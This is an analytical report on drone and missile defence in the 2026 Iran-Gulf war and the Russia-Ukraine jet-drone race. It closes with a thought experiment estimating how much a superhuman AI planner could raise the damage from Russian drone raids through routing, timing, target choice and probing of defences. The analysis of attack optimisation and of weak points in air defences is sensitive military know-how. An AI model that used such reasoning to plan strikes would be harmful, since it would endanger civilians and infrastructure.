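The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and all six Arab Gulf monarchies. The UAE received about 55% of the strikes CSIS recorded in the Gulf in the first week.

By March 7 the UAE had detected 1,184 drones and intercepted 1,110, and 74 had fallen inside the country (Harding, *Iran's 'fire and revenge' attacks falter against Gulf air defences*). Binnie (2026), *Iran conflict 2026*, Middle East Eye and Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack* give earlier totals. Subtracting each total from the next gives the figures for each period.

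| Period | Drones detected | Not intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 209 | 14 | 93.3% |
| March 1 | 332 | 21 | 93.7% |
| March 2 | 148 | 9 | 93.9% |
| March 3–7 | 495 | 30 | 93.9% |
| Total | 1,184 | 74 | 93.8% |

The rate hardly changed, although March 1 brought more than three times as many drones as an average day later that week. At the national level, the UAE's defense shows no sign of saturation or exhaustion in the first week. The figures come from the UAE's own defense ministry and are easy to misread. Breaking Defense's *‘Nightmare scenario’ for GCC countries, region as Iran unloads drones and missiles* (2026) lists 541 interceptions by March 1 and another 35 drones that fell, but the 541 already included those 35.

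*The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026) reports that the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles by the ceasefire on April 8. It puts the interception rate "consistently above 95%", slightly higher than the official record for the first week. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the UAE published only detections after March 9, so outsiders cannot check the later rate. The 2,256 may be the number of drones detected. If about 6% kept getting through, around 140 drones would have done so in total.

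The other Gulf states published less data. Kuwait claimed to have intercepted 283 drones and 97 ballistic missiles by March 1. Qatar faced mostly missiles and said it had stopped 11 of 12 drones. Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026) gives a combined total for the six countries as of June.

The ceasefire reduced the attacks but did not end them. According to CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, US forces shot down four drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz on June 5, and Iran fired seven ballistic missiles toward Kuwait and Bahrain hours later. *Iran's army says it targeted US assets at Kuwait base* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and Borbon, 2026) reports that Bahrain and Kuwait were again defending against Iranian attacks on November 18. Iran said its drones had targeted Patriot batteries there.

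### What got through

The best record of the damage is *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) by ACLED, which tracks political violence. It lists 172 attacks by Iran and allied groups on non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf countries between February 28 and July 30. Energy sites accounted for 48% of the attacks, and airports and ports for 27%. In total, 122 attacks caused damage, and 25 of those killed or injured people.

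That is 71%, which can be consistent with an interception rate above 90% because ACLED counts attacks, and one attack can involve many drones or missiles. A drone that a fighter shoots down over the desert also has no obvious target, so it is unlikely to be counted as an attack on infrastructure. ACLED lists 18 of the 27 attacks in Saudi Arabia as intercepted, compared with 9 of 49 in the UAE. Some of that difference may come from reporting, since Saudi Arabia usually announces where it intercepted something.

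A few drones caused great economic harm. *War Comes to the Gulf* (Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first three days, Iran sent drones singly or in pairs against the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia and two industrial cities in Qatar. QatarEnergy stopped production as a precaution. A handful of attacks on tankers deterred most commercial shipping from using the Strait of Hormuz. Fainberg and Fadlon report, however, that infrastructure and financial activity in the UAE continued with little disruption.

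Defending against drones also caused losses. Dent and colleagues attribute much of the early damage in the Gulf to debris from interceptions. Defense One (2026) reports that friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait.

### Which weapons stopped the drones

No Gulf state has published how many drones each type of weapon shot down. According to CSIS, the Gulf states mostly used helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and short-range ground defenses against drones, and generally kept Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles. An early March Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times, said Gulf forces were also firing Patriots at Shaheds. Both accounts may be right, since an analyst in the same article expected the defenders to become more selective as stocks fell.

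Grieco's estimate is consistent with defenders using a mixture of weapons. If a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, a ratio of 20 to 28 means the defender spends $400,000 to $1.4 million per drone, which is about the price of an air-to-air missile. TWZ, an American defense news site, gives $450,000 for the short-range AIM-9X and about $1 million for the AIM-120. A video from March 9 shows an Emirati F-16 flying slowly at very low altitude behind what looks like a Shahed and firing a Sidewinder, the missile family that includes the AIM-9X (The Aviationist (2026)).

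American jets could fire much cheaper guided rockets. An F-15E can carry 42 of them, which together cost about as much as one AIM-120 missile, and still have room for eight air-to-air missiles. US forces also used purpose-built interceptors such as the Coyote, and Ukrainian crews brought their own interceptor drones.

### How quickly the stocks fell

The strain was heaviest on Patriot and the higher-reaching THAAD, the two American systems that stop ballistic missiles. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* gives CSIS's estimates of the US stocks, whose exact size is secret.

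| Interceptor | Before the war | April 8 | July 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,300 | About 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

The United States used roughly 1,270 Patriot interceptors in less than six weeks. Replacing them would take almost four years at the current production rate of about 650 a year, half of which go to allies. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts the time at three years or more. Deliveries from the large order in the 2027 budget will not start until May 2029.

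The UAE must have come close to using up its own interceptors. The missile expert Fabian Hoffmann calculated that it had ordered fewer than 1,000 of this kind. Firing two at each of the 537 ballistic missiles would have taken 1,074. American batteries probably helped, and the UAE's South Korean and Israeli systems may have stopped some of the missiles.

In early March Hoffmann said that Gulf defenders could keep up their rate of fire for at most another week. They lasted until the ceasefire, but his warning assumed that heavy attacks would continue, and Iran's launches had already begun to decline.

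It is unclear how much of the shortage is due to drones. Defenders probably fired most of the Patriots they used at ballistic missiles. But if they had fired one at each of a tenth of the 2,256 drones launched at the UAE, they would have used about 226 missiles, or more than four months of production.

Other countries felt the shortage too. In August a US defense official called the American supply of Patriot missiles in Europe "beyond critical", according to Arab News' *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026). Meanwhile, Ukraine was urgently seeking Patriots to use against Russian ballistic missiles, Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports.

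### Interception and strikes on launchers

Fewer drones also get through when fewer are launched, and launches in the Gulf fell steeply. The UAE detected about 270 drones a day in the first two days, but averaged only 56 a day over the 40 days to the ceasefire. Had Iran kept up the initial rate, it would have launched about 10,800 drones at the UAE. At the same interception rate, some 680 would have got through, nearly five times the estimated 140 that did. To hold the number to 140, the UAE would have had to intercept 98.7% of the drones, with enough munitions for more than 10,000 interceptions.

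The fall in launches thus did more to limit the damage than any realistic improvement in the defense could have. How much American and Israeli attacks contributed to the fall is harder to say. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, counted roughly 800 strikes on drone-launching units and storage sites (NTD's *CENTCOM Commander Says Reports Iran Has Regained Access to Missile Sites* (2026)). But launches across the Gulf dropped sharply as early as March 2, when the bombing had barely begun. In its study of the first week, CSIS interprets this as a planned change from an opening shock to a pace Iran could sustain. In its later study, CSIS also mentions disrupted command and a wish to save munitions.

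The size of Iran's remaining arsenal is also disputed. Cooper told the Senate in May that Iran had only 10% of its drones left, according to The Times of Israel's *Brad Cooper* (2026). UPI reports that he rejected accounts of intelligence assessments that Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity. Those accounts concern missiles, so both claims could be true. The November attacks show only that Iran still had, or had rebuilt, enough drones to threaten its neighbors.

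### Did the defense succeed?

Iran apparently hoped its attacks would make the Gulf states press Washington to end the war. In *Air and Missile Defense in the Gulf*, written during the war's first weeks, Rose argues that this coercion largely failed because the defenders stopped roughly 90% of the drones and missiles. Rose had helped build the region's missile defense cooperation as a US official.

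Fainberg and Fadlon also praise the UAE's performance, but they argue that Iran's cheap drones served mainly to use up expensive interceptors, and that a defense that depends on constant resupply loses value as the war goes on. In March the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency package for the UAE.

Up to the April ceasefire, the military evidence favors Rose. In late July, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that Iranian attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without diminishing coalition operations. That is a success if the standard is blunting an attack, although much of it was due to the fall in launches. The political result is less clear. After the ceasefire the UAE restored flights and trade with Iran, and from mid-June Iran did not attack Emirati infrastructure. Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran in early July.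 Iran's pressure may therefore have had some effect on the UAE, but its effect on Kuwait and Bahrain was close to the opposite of what Iran wanted.

The best evidence that defense used too many interceptors comes from Saudi Arabia. Analysts estimate that it had used 86% of its interceptors by July, when its ceasefire with the Houthis broke down, according to Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia turns to Ukraine, South Korea and others to counter attacks* (2026). In October a Houthi cruise missile hit Riyadh's airport and killed 13 people. By then, Saudi forces were moving batteries to protect palaces and energy sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia running low on interceptors to defend against Houthi missile strikes* (2026).

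The Saudi-led coalition's spokesman denied any shortage to Reuters on November 29, and a research center in Riyadh put Saudi Arabia's interception rate above 92% by October. There could still be local shortages despite a high national rate. The airport strike does not prove that Saudi Arabia had run out, however. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the country is too big for complete radar coverage and that the Houthis send weapons through the gaps.

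### Israel, the Red Sea, and India and Pakistan

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 lasted one night, so stocks mattered less. Iran launched 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 110 ballistic missiles, and US forces shot down more than 80 of the drones (JNS's *US shot down over 80 drones, six ballistic missiles*). The drones had to fly so far that fighters from several countries had time to reach them. Some F-15E crews tried and failed to hit drones with laser-guided bombs, according to TWZ.

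In June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel over 12 days, and the defenders stopped about 90%. Israel still had to ration its interceptors and let missiles hit some civilian areas to protect strategic sites, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026). In the 2026 war, the United States may have used up to 80% of its THAAD interceptors defending Israel, according to Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026). CSIS's estimates imply that it used 42 to 49% over the whole war, so 80% is probably too high.

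US ships in the Red Sea fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles in roughly a year of defending against the Houthis, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. That is roughly one every two days, compared with more than 30 Patriots a day in the Iran war. In the Red Sea too, the interceptors cost much more than the drones, but a captain with a crew of several hundred to protect has good reason to fire one anyway.

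The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted only four days, so it mainly tested the weapons each side had ready at the start. It gives little evidence of how long either side could have kept replacing them.

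## How fast attackers and defenders adapted

The fighting between India and Pakistan ended before either side could have changed its weapons much. Russia and Ukraine have had nearly five years to answer each other's drones and defenses. The adaptation lag is the time between the large-scale use of a measure and the large-scale use of an effective answer to it. To measure the lag, one has to keep four dates apart:

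- the first prototype
- the first use in combat
- mass use
- an effective answer at scale

The lag is the time from a weapon's mass use to an effective countermeasure. The time between its first combat use and mass use is a warning period, when the other side can study the weapon before it does much harm.

Published accounts often confuse these dates. The Financial Times dates the first use of the Geran-5 to January 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026), while CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine* gives August. A few launches in January and regular use from August would explain both, but the choice of date changes any calculated lag by seven months.

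Estimates that the two sides answer each other within weeks and that they take a year can both be right. The time depends on what has to change and on whether one counts to the first new drone or to large-scale use. Ukrainians built a fiber-optic FPV drone a week after the first documented Russian one, but Russia needed another five months to use such drones on a large scale. Crews can change software, radio frequencies and routes quickly because they already have the equipment, while a new engine needs suppliers and an assembly line. According to *Залізо, ротори й кабінетна глухота* (Shulman, 2026), an article for Texty, Russia caught Ukraine off guard in the spring and early summer of 2025 just by flying its propeller-driven Shaheds higher.

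In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a London School of Economics study, Matlack and Gill (2026) write that a drone produced today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures in six months. They offer this as a rule of thumb and do not derive it from data.

The lag also depends on when the defender starts work. If an answer takes *D* months to develop and produce in quantity, and the defender starts *s* months before the attacker's mass use, then

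lag = max(0, *D* − *s*).

A defender that starts a 12-month program when the new drones arrive in large numbers will lag by 12 months. Starting the program a year earlier eliminates the lag.

### From propellers to jet engines

Iran presented a jet-powered Shahed, the Shahed-238, in November 2023. *Воздушный тупик* (Snegirev, 2026), an opinion piece by a military commentator, says Ukraine's Air Force confirmed shooting one down on the night of January 8–9, 2024. Russia's own Geran-3 followed in early 2025. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes it as essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet in place of the piston engine. Observers first sighted the Geran-4 in the summer of 2025, and Russia has produced it in series since January 2026, according to Welsch.

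The speeds and ranges in the table come from CNA, which attributes the Geran-5's range to Russian sources.

| Model | First reported use | Top speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (propeller) | 2022 | 185 km/h | Up to 2,500 km |
| Geran-3 | Early 2025 | 330 km/h | 600 km |
| Geran-4 | Summer 2025 | 500 km/h | 850 km |
| Geran-5 | January or August 2026 | 600 km/h | Up to 1,000 km |

Some sources claim higher speeds. Moskalenko says the new jets fly at more than 800 km/h, and a Ukrainian lawmaker said in November that the newest might reach 1,000 km/h (Mukhina 2026, *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

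Jet-powered drones remained a small part of Russia's attacks until the summer of 2026. Ukrainian military data in Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* show about 450 launches in June and 2,850 in August. Other counts are somewhat lower for June and similar for August. The Kyiv Independent reports that by then Ukraine's military intelligence estimated Russia was making around 3,000 jet drones a month, more than it was making of the Geran-2. Ukraine therefore had about 30 months between the first confirmed jet drone over its territory and their mass use in July 2026, and about a year from the first sighting of the Geran-4.

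Many of the new drones also carry 16-channel antennas that resist the false satellite signals Ukraine had used to divert older Shaheds, a Ukrainian industry source told Reuters. Countering the speed and altitude their engines gave them would therefore not have been enough to restore Ukraine's earlier defense.

### Interception from August to December 2026

As of the end of August, the Air Force had shot down only 30% of the jet-powered drones in recent attacks, a source in Ukraine's air defense command told The Economist, according to NV's *Росія обійшла санкції та придбала обладнання для 3D-друку деталей турбін реактивних БпЛА*. UNN's *There will be more enemy jet-powered drones* cautions that this is not an overall rate, since results depend on the route and on which weapons are nearby. President Zelensky put the rate at 57% in a speech on September 28, according to the Kyiv Independent's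 *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026).

In October the General Staff reported that Ukraine had stopped nearly 60% of Geran-4 drones over the previous three months, but gave no figure for the Geran-5. The rate for all jet-powered Shaheds reached 77% in the week of November 22 to 28. The following week, Russia launched more than 1,750 drones, over two-thirds of them jets, and Ukraine stopped more than 900 of the jets, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили близько 82 російських дронів* (2026). Those figures also give a rate of about 77%.

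In the table below, the launch figures for September and October are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of jets stopped by the interception rate. The launch figures for July come from Harasym and colleagues at Texty.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Interception rate | Leakage per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 15 | No figure | No figure |
| July | 48 | No figure | No figure |
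| August | 92 | About 30% in some attacks | No figure |
| September | About 113 | 57% | About 49 |
| October | About 131 | 66% | About 45 |
| November 22–28 | 161 | 77% | 36 |
| November 28–December 4 | About 167 | About 77% | About 38 |

The interception rate rose by 20 percentage points between September and late November, but the number of jets getting through each day fell by only about a quarter, because Russia launched over 40% more of them.

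If 75% is enough to count as an effective answer, Ukraine's lag was about four months from July. By the 90% standard it achieved against propeller-driven drones, Ukraine still had no effective answer in early December, and the lag was still growing.

Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters in September that fast, cheap interceptors would eventually erode Russia's advantage. The advantage has shrunk, but largely because Ukraine used fighters and other weapons it already had. Air-to-air missiles are running short, so that defense may not last through a long campaign.

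### What Russia paid for speed

Jet-powered drones cost Russia more than propeller-driven Shaheds, which cost about $35,000 each. Early jet-powered versions cost over $100,000 each, according to Snegirev, who cites The Economist. The price fell to about $50,000–70,000 after Russia acquired equipment for 3D-printing turbine parts.

One way to judge the exchange is to compare how many drones get through for the same money. Jets do better as long as

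(1 − *i*ⱼ) / *c*ⱼ > (1 − *i*ₚ) / *c*ₚ,

where *i* is the interception rate and *c* the price, with *j* for jets and *p* for propeller-driven drones. If Ukraine stops 90% of the propeller-driven drones, $35 million buys Russia 1,000 of them, and 100 get through. For the same money it gets 500 to 700 jets, of which 115 to 161 get through at an interception rate of 77%. The jets lose their advantage when Ukraine stops 80% of them at the higher price or 86% at the lower one. At the original price of $100,000, the threshold would have been about 71%, and Ukraine passed it in November. Cheaper production may therefore have mattered as much to Russia as speed did.

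This comparison leaves out the warhead, accuracy and the value of the target. The Geran-3 has a smaller warhead than the Geran-2, and all the jets have a shorter range, which limits where Russia can launch them from to reach western Ukraine. But according to NV, The Economist reports that jets hit important sites that ballistic missiles had failed to hit in four years.

Russia's monthly drone launches also fell, from 7,503 in May to 4,861 in July. Welsch thinks the main cause was the conversion of production from piston to jet engines. Kyle Glen, a researcher at the Centre for Information Resilience, told the Kyiv Independent that jets are more expensive and harder to build. But in the last full week of November Russia launched about 273 drones a day, compared with 242 a day in May, although the counts may not cover exactly the same attacks.

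Dependence on China may hurt Russia more in the long run. The head of the security company DroneSec calls Russia "critically dependent" on Chinese components, Meduza reports. In August Ukrainian intelligence described bottlenecks in Russia's own engine production that forced it to buy expensive Chinese engines, according to Welsch. In September a Ukrainian intelligence official, Vadym Skibitskyi, said sanctions were already causing Russia trouble with those imports. If so, the trouble had not stopped the growth by the end of November. Launches in October exceeded the estimated output of 3,000 a month, so Russia must have increased production, used up stocks or both.

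### Why the warnings did not produce an answer

An unnamed officer quoted by Shulman says that Ukrainian military analysts warned in closed memos as early as May 2023 that Russia was speeding up work on jet-powered weapons, and that two successive Air Force commanders did not respond. Shulman blames senior officials who believed Russian engineers were incompetent, and commanders who were used to ground operations and paid little attention to electronics and supply chains. He writes that nobody in the army leadership or the defense ministry ordered the necessary development in time.

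The account of the memos comes from one anonymous source, who may want to blame others. But public evidence also shows that Ukraine had time to prepare. Iran displayed its jet-powered drone, and Ukraine shot one down two months later. In June 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said Russia planned for 50% of its strike drones to be jet-powered.

An engineer on an interceptor program told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had introduced jets slowly enough to give his team advance notice, and that the team had already been making its existing models faster. But Mukhina reports that most of the interceptors manufacturers had called ready the previous winter turned out not to be. Economy minister Oleksandr Kravchenko said Ukraine "had not fully anticipated" how quickly Russia would develop the jets and use them against so many targets.

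An interceptor that reaches 370 km/h can catch a Geran-3 but not a Geran-4 at full speed. Even a team that began work in early 2025 would have needed a new design a year later if it had designed for the drone it could examine at the time. Moskalenko estimates that interceptors now need to reach at least 450 km/h, and that even then they would catch only jets that turn or slow down to save fuel.

Production was another obstacle. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defense committee, said in September that Ukraine could design interceptors that were fast enough but would find it very hard to make them cheaply in large numbers, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). In ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), manufacturers told the Associated Press that building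 enough of the new models and training pilots could take up to six months. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Meduza, that Ukraine had developed one of the first jet-powered drones two years earlier but lacked the resources to mass-produce it.

Early warning helped engineers more than it helped procurement officials. In September Ukraine had plenty of prototypes but needed thousands of interceptors and crews to fly them.

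### Four cases compared

The next table lists the jets with fiber-optic control, interceptor drones and road nets. Each row gives the measure, then the other side's response.

| Measure | First prototype | First combat use | Mass use | Effective answer at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered Shaheds | By November 2023 | January 2024 | July–August 2026 | Partial: 77% intercepted in late November 2026 |
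| Fiber-optic drones | 2022, according to one manufacturer | Late 2023 or March 2024 | August 2024 | Partial: 534 km of road nets by the end of 2025 |
| Interceptor drones | No reliable date | By mid-2025 against Shaheds | Winter 2025–26 | Jet-powered Shaheds, July–August 2026 |
| Road nets | No reliable date | By April 2025 | 2026 | Not measured, though some drones could get past nets by autumn 2026 |

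Nets were among the simplest defenses but also among the slowest to install. Engineers began covering roads eight months after Russia's mass use of fiber-optic drones in Kursk, and they had covered only 534 km after 16 months. Progress depended on repairs and on labor, since crews had to put up poles along every kilometer of road. At February 2026's pace, the additional 4,000 km that Ukraine promised would take almost two and a half years.

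The main limit on fiber-optic drones was the supply of affordable fiber. Ukrainian crews quickly learned from combat which drones worked, but those lessons could not fix badly wound spools.

Interceptor drones spread faster because manufacturers could adapt cheap commercial parts, until crews and radar became the bottleneck. Russia sent jet-powered drones in large numbers about six months after interceptors came into mass use. Iran had shown a jet-powered Shahed well before Ukrainian crews were regularly shooting down the older type with interceptors, so the dates only partly fit Meduza's account that Russia developed the jets in response to Ukraine's interceptor network. The interceptors' success probably persuaded Russia to mass-produce a design it already had. In the formula above, Russia had a large *s*.

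These measures all worked well enough for an army to adopt them widely, so they may make adaptation look more reliable than it is. Shaheds with air-to-air missiles appeared in December 2025 and remained rare in public reports. Many other experiments probably failed without anyone reporting them.

Each round of adaptation adds to the people and equipment a defender must maintain, because it has to keep its older defenses too. Ukraine still needs mobile fire groups and propeller-driven interceptors because Russia continues to launch slow Shaheds, especially in bad weather. Moskalenko adds that Russian crews periodically retest routes where they used to suffer losses, to see whether the defenses there have weakened.

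### Training and feedback from the front

Ukraine's greatest institutional advantage is probably the close contact between soldiers and manufacturers. More than 2,000 private companies supply the armed forces or are trying to, and at least 200 kinds of uncrewed platform are in use, according to Matlack and Gill. Manufacturers send instructors to military training centers and also learn there how their products fail. At one center, instructors have to practice with experienced operators for two or three days a month. Individual instructors decide about 30% of the curriculum, so they can change that part without waiting for the General Staff.

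Many of the people Matlack and Gill interviewed estimated that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Nobody measured this, and instructors and manufacturers both have reasons to stress training. Still, training limits how quickly an army can use a new drone. A recruit in the 1st Azov Corps trains for more than three and a half months before joining a combat crew, with 51 days of basic training, five weeks at a drone center, and three or four weeks with the corps itself. An experienced pilot can switch to a new model sooner, which is one reason Ukraine's existing crews are valuable even when jets outrun their interceptors.

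Ukraine's central institutions have adapted more slowly than its front-line units. Relentless FPV drone attacks had begun by December 2023, but the army did not add days on countering drones to its basic training until October 2025. Brigades and volunteer groups provided much of the missing training. Three of the largest volunteer organizations have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022.

Russia's strength has been moving a chosen design into mass production. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Wall Street Journal that Western militaries should learn from how quickly it does this. Russia assembles Gerans in very large numbers at one main plant in Yelabuga, while Ukraine spreads its orders over many companies and designs. Ukraine's system is good at producing alternatives, but its manufacturers have struggled to scale up products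 that need scarce parts such as jet engines. Its output of interceptor drones shows that Ukraine can also produce on a huge scale when parts are cheap and the armed forces know what they want.

### Militaries at peace

Armies at peace usually lack both the feedback and the urgency needed to adapt quickly. Lithuania's pilot version of Sky Fortress came 27 months after developers demonstrated the system to NATO members, and by then Russia was already switching to jet-powered drones. If each round of adaptation takes six months, as Matlack and Gill estimate, a drone that took 27 months to buy would be more than four rounds out of date on delivery.

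The quick dispatch of Ukrainian crews to the Gulf suggests that armies can shorten some of these delays when they have to. Training is harder to speed up, as the shortage of interceptor operators in the United Arab Emirates showed.

Caution about buying drones in peacetime is partly reasonable. A country that stockpiled interceptors in 2025 would now own thousands that cannot catch a Geran-4. Trained crews, contracts that allow design changes, and factories that can expand quickly could stay useful for longer. Matlack and Gill recommend including manufacturers in military training so that the companies receive data from exercises and soldiers learn to adapt. NATO has little comparable combat experience, and in March 2026 Ukraine stopped sending recruits to train in partner countries, partly for that reason.

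## What direction by a superhuman AI could change

Human planners, engineers and crews produced the changes in Russian attacks that Ukraine has had to respond to so far. One way to see how much more a superhuman AI might add is to replace only the planner and keep the same drones, engines, warheads and launch crews. In October 2026 Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, and Ukraine reported destroying 4,859 of them. If a superhuman AI had directed those drones, how many more would have got through than the 1,614 not reported destroyed, and how much more damage would they have done?

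"Superhuman direction" here means that one system makes the decisions for the whole force, including how many drones fly, when, by which routes and against what, and revises them after each raid. Onboard autonomy, by contrast, is software inside a single drone. The jet-powered Geran-4, for example, can keep following its target after losing contact with its operator, whether or not the raid is well planned. Superhuman direction also differs from a swarm that coordinates by local rules, in which each drone reacts only to its neighbors, perhaps by keeping a set distance and matching their course. Such a swarm can hold together when it loses members, but nobody has decided where to concentrate its effort.

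An AI planner could do without both. Most Shaheds follow a route that the crew loads before takeoff, and software could write those routes.

### How much room the October figures leave

The damage from a month of attacks is roughly

*N* × *ℓ* × *h* × *V*,

where *N* is the number of drones launched, *ℓ* the share that get through, *h* the share of those that hit something, and *V* the average damage per hit. The thought experiment fixes *N*. October's *ℓ* was 25%, so even a planner that made the defense useless could only quadruple it. By Welsch's estimates for April and May 2026, 17 to 25% of the drones that got through missed, so perfect accuracy would add between a fifth and a third. *V* has no such ceiling, since one hit can burn a field or stop a factory.

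Most of the drones that got through in October were jet-powered. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds stopped. At the official interception rate of 66%, that means Russia launched about 4,070 and about 1,385 got through, so only about 230 of the 1,614 drones that got through were propeller-driven. The launch estimate is consistent with a statement by Defense Minister Yevhenii Khmara, in 24 Канал's *Понад 4 тисячі дронів і 153 ракети* (2026), that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones that month.

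The table compares the effect of engines with two guesses at the effect of planning. The engine rows keep each class's interception rate at its October level. The planning rows multiply October's leakage by increases that Russia's human planners have already achieved, at least for a while.

| October's 6,473 drones | Leakage | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1,614 | 75% |
| If all had propellers | 712 | 89% |
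| If all had jet engines | 2,201 | 66% |
| If the share getting through grew as it did in October 2025 | About 2,480 | 62% |
| If every raid went as badly for Ukraine as the worst in February 2026 | About 3,480 | 46% |

Jet engines increased the number of drones that got through by a factor of about 2.3, from 712 to 1,614. Planning would have an equally large effect only if every raid matched Ukraine's worst results in February, when its interception rate averaged 87% but fell as low as 72%. The low rates are partly due to attacks near the border, where few crews can reach the drones, so a planner could repeat those rates only by giving up targets farther inside the country.

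### Allocation and timing

Defending against a raid of several hundred drones is a large scheduling problem, and a human staff has time to compare only a few solutions. Armed forces have wanted AI for this kind of work for years. The United States started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and RAND (2026) reports that the Chinese military regards AI as central to its modernization. Published results are much rarer than such statements of intent.

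The best evidence comes from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments. In DASH-2, staff and software planned how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times as fast per plan. It also reports that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software, after two weeks of development, was about as accurate as the humans.

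The software did better in DASH-3. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute and 97% of those plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best software with typical human performance, and "viable" is a rating of the plan, not the result of a fight. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

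Faster planning alone would do little for the October planner. According to Welsch, Russia was still mounting three or four major waves a month in July, which gave planners about a week to prepare each one. An AI would have to produce better plans to make much difference. Its speed would matter more once the drones were in the air, because it could reroute any that still had a working link.

October 2025 is the nearest thing to a real test of planning, because Russia changed its plan while flying much the same drones. Kyiv Dialogue describes a modified plan that targeted the energy sector more directly. Russia launched 6% fewer drones than in September, yet the share that got through rose from 13% to 20%. But Russia also fired more than three times as many ballistic missiles as in September, and cloud hampered the defenders. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) links the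 higher hit rate to a saturation strategy, which relied on nearly three times as many drones as a year earlier. In November Ukraine's interception rate recovered to 84%, so Russia lost more than half of its gain within a month.

A planner could also save up drones for a few very large raids. The largest Russian attack up to the end of May 2026 was on April 24, with 948 drones in 24 hours, according to Kyiv Dialogue. October's drones would be enough for about seven raids of that size. But raids on this scale did not break Ukraine's defense, which stopped 89% of the drones in April and 91.5% in May, when one raid included 892 drones. Nearly all of those drones had propellers. Large raids might work better with jet-powered drones, because crews have less time to engage each one.

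Bad weather would limit an AI's drone attacks as it limits people's, though better forecasting could help the AI choose which nights to attack. Britain's defence ministry thought that bad weather probably reduced Russian launches in October 2025, and that quiet spells often gave way to peaks of 400 to 650 drones, according to UNN's *In October, Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones at Ukraine* (2025).

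### Choice of targets

Even if the number of drones getting through stayed at 1,614, a planner could increase the damage by choosing targets whose loss would hurt more. Human staffs have an incomplete picture of what their enemy depends on. An AI that better understood the links between power, transport and industry might find weak points they have missed.

Russia's human planners have already shown how much target choice can matter. In July 2026 they shifted the campaign toward the Black Sea ports, hitting 67 port facilities and 35 ships in port, according to Welsch. About 90% of Ukraine's grain and oilseed exports pass through the ports of the Odesa region, and the agriculture ministry forecast that wheat exports could fall up to 53% short of expectations. Finding this target did not require superhuman insight. About 80% of the attacks on port facilities used the Banderol, a jet-powered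 cross between a drone and a cruise missile, so drones were not the main weapon.

How much an AI would add is very uncertain, because human planners already have the obvious targets on their list. Better targeting also wouldn't increase the payload, which would be about 81 tonnes of explosive for the 1,614 drones at 50 kg each. Defenders would learn from the attacker's choice of targets too, as Ukraine did when it put concrete around its transformers.

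### Learning from each raid

Human staffs often learn slowly from a raid because reports are incomplete and someone has to compare them. Russia already collects some of the data a superhuman AI would need to learn faster. It has flown Shaheds on reconnaissance to prepare later strikes with more destructive weapons, according to Kyiv Dialogue. The Gerbera-2, a new version of the Gerbera decoy drone, carries cameras to spot Ukrainian interceptors, 24 Канал reports.

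An AI could analyze all of this within minutes, but random variation would limit how much it could learn from the results. Suppose 25% of drones get through on one route and 30% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a planner needs about 1,250 drones on each route, which together make up nearly 40% of October's launches. If the shares are 25% and 40%, about 150 drones on each route are enough, or less than two days' launches in total. A superhuman planner would find large weaknesses quickly, as a competent staff should, but would have to launch many drones to find small ones.

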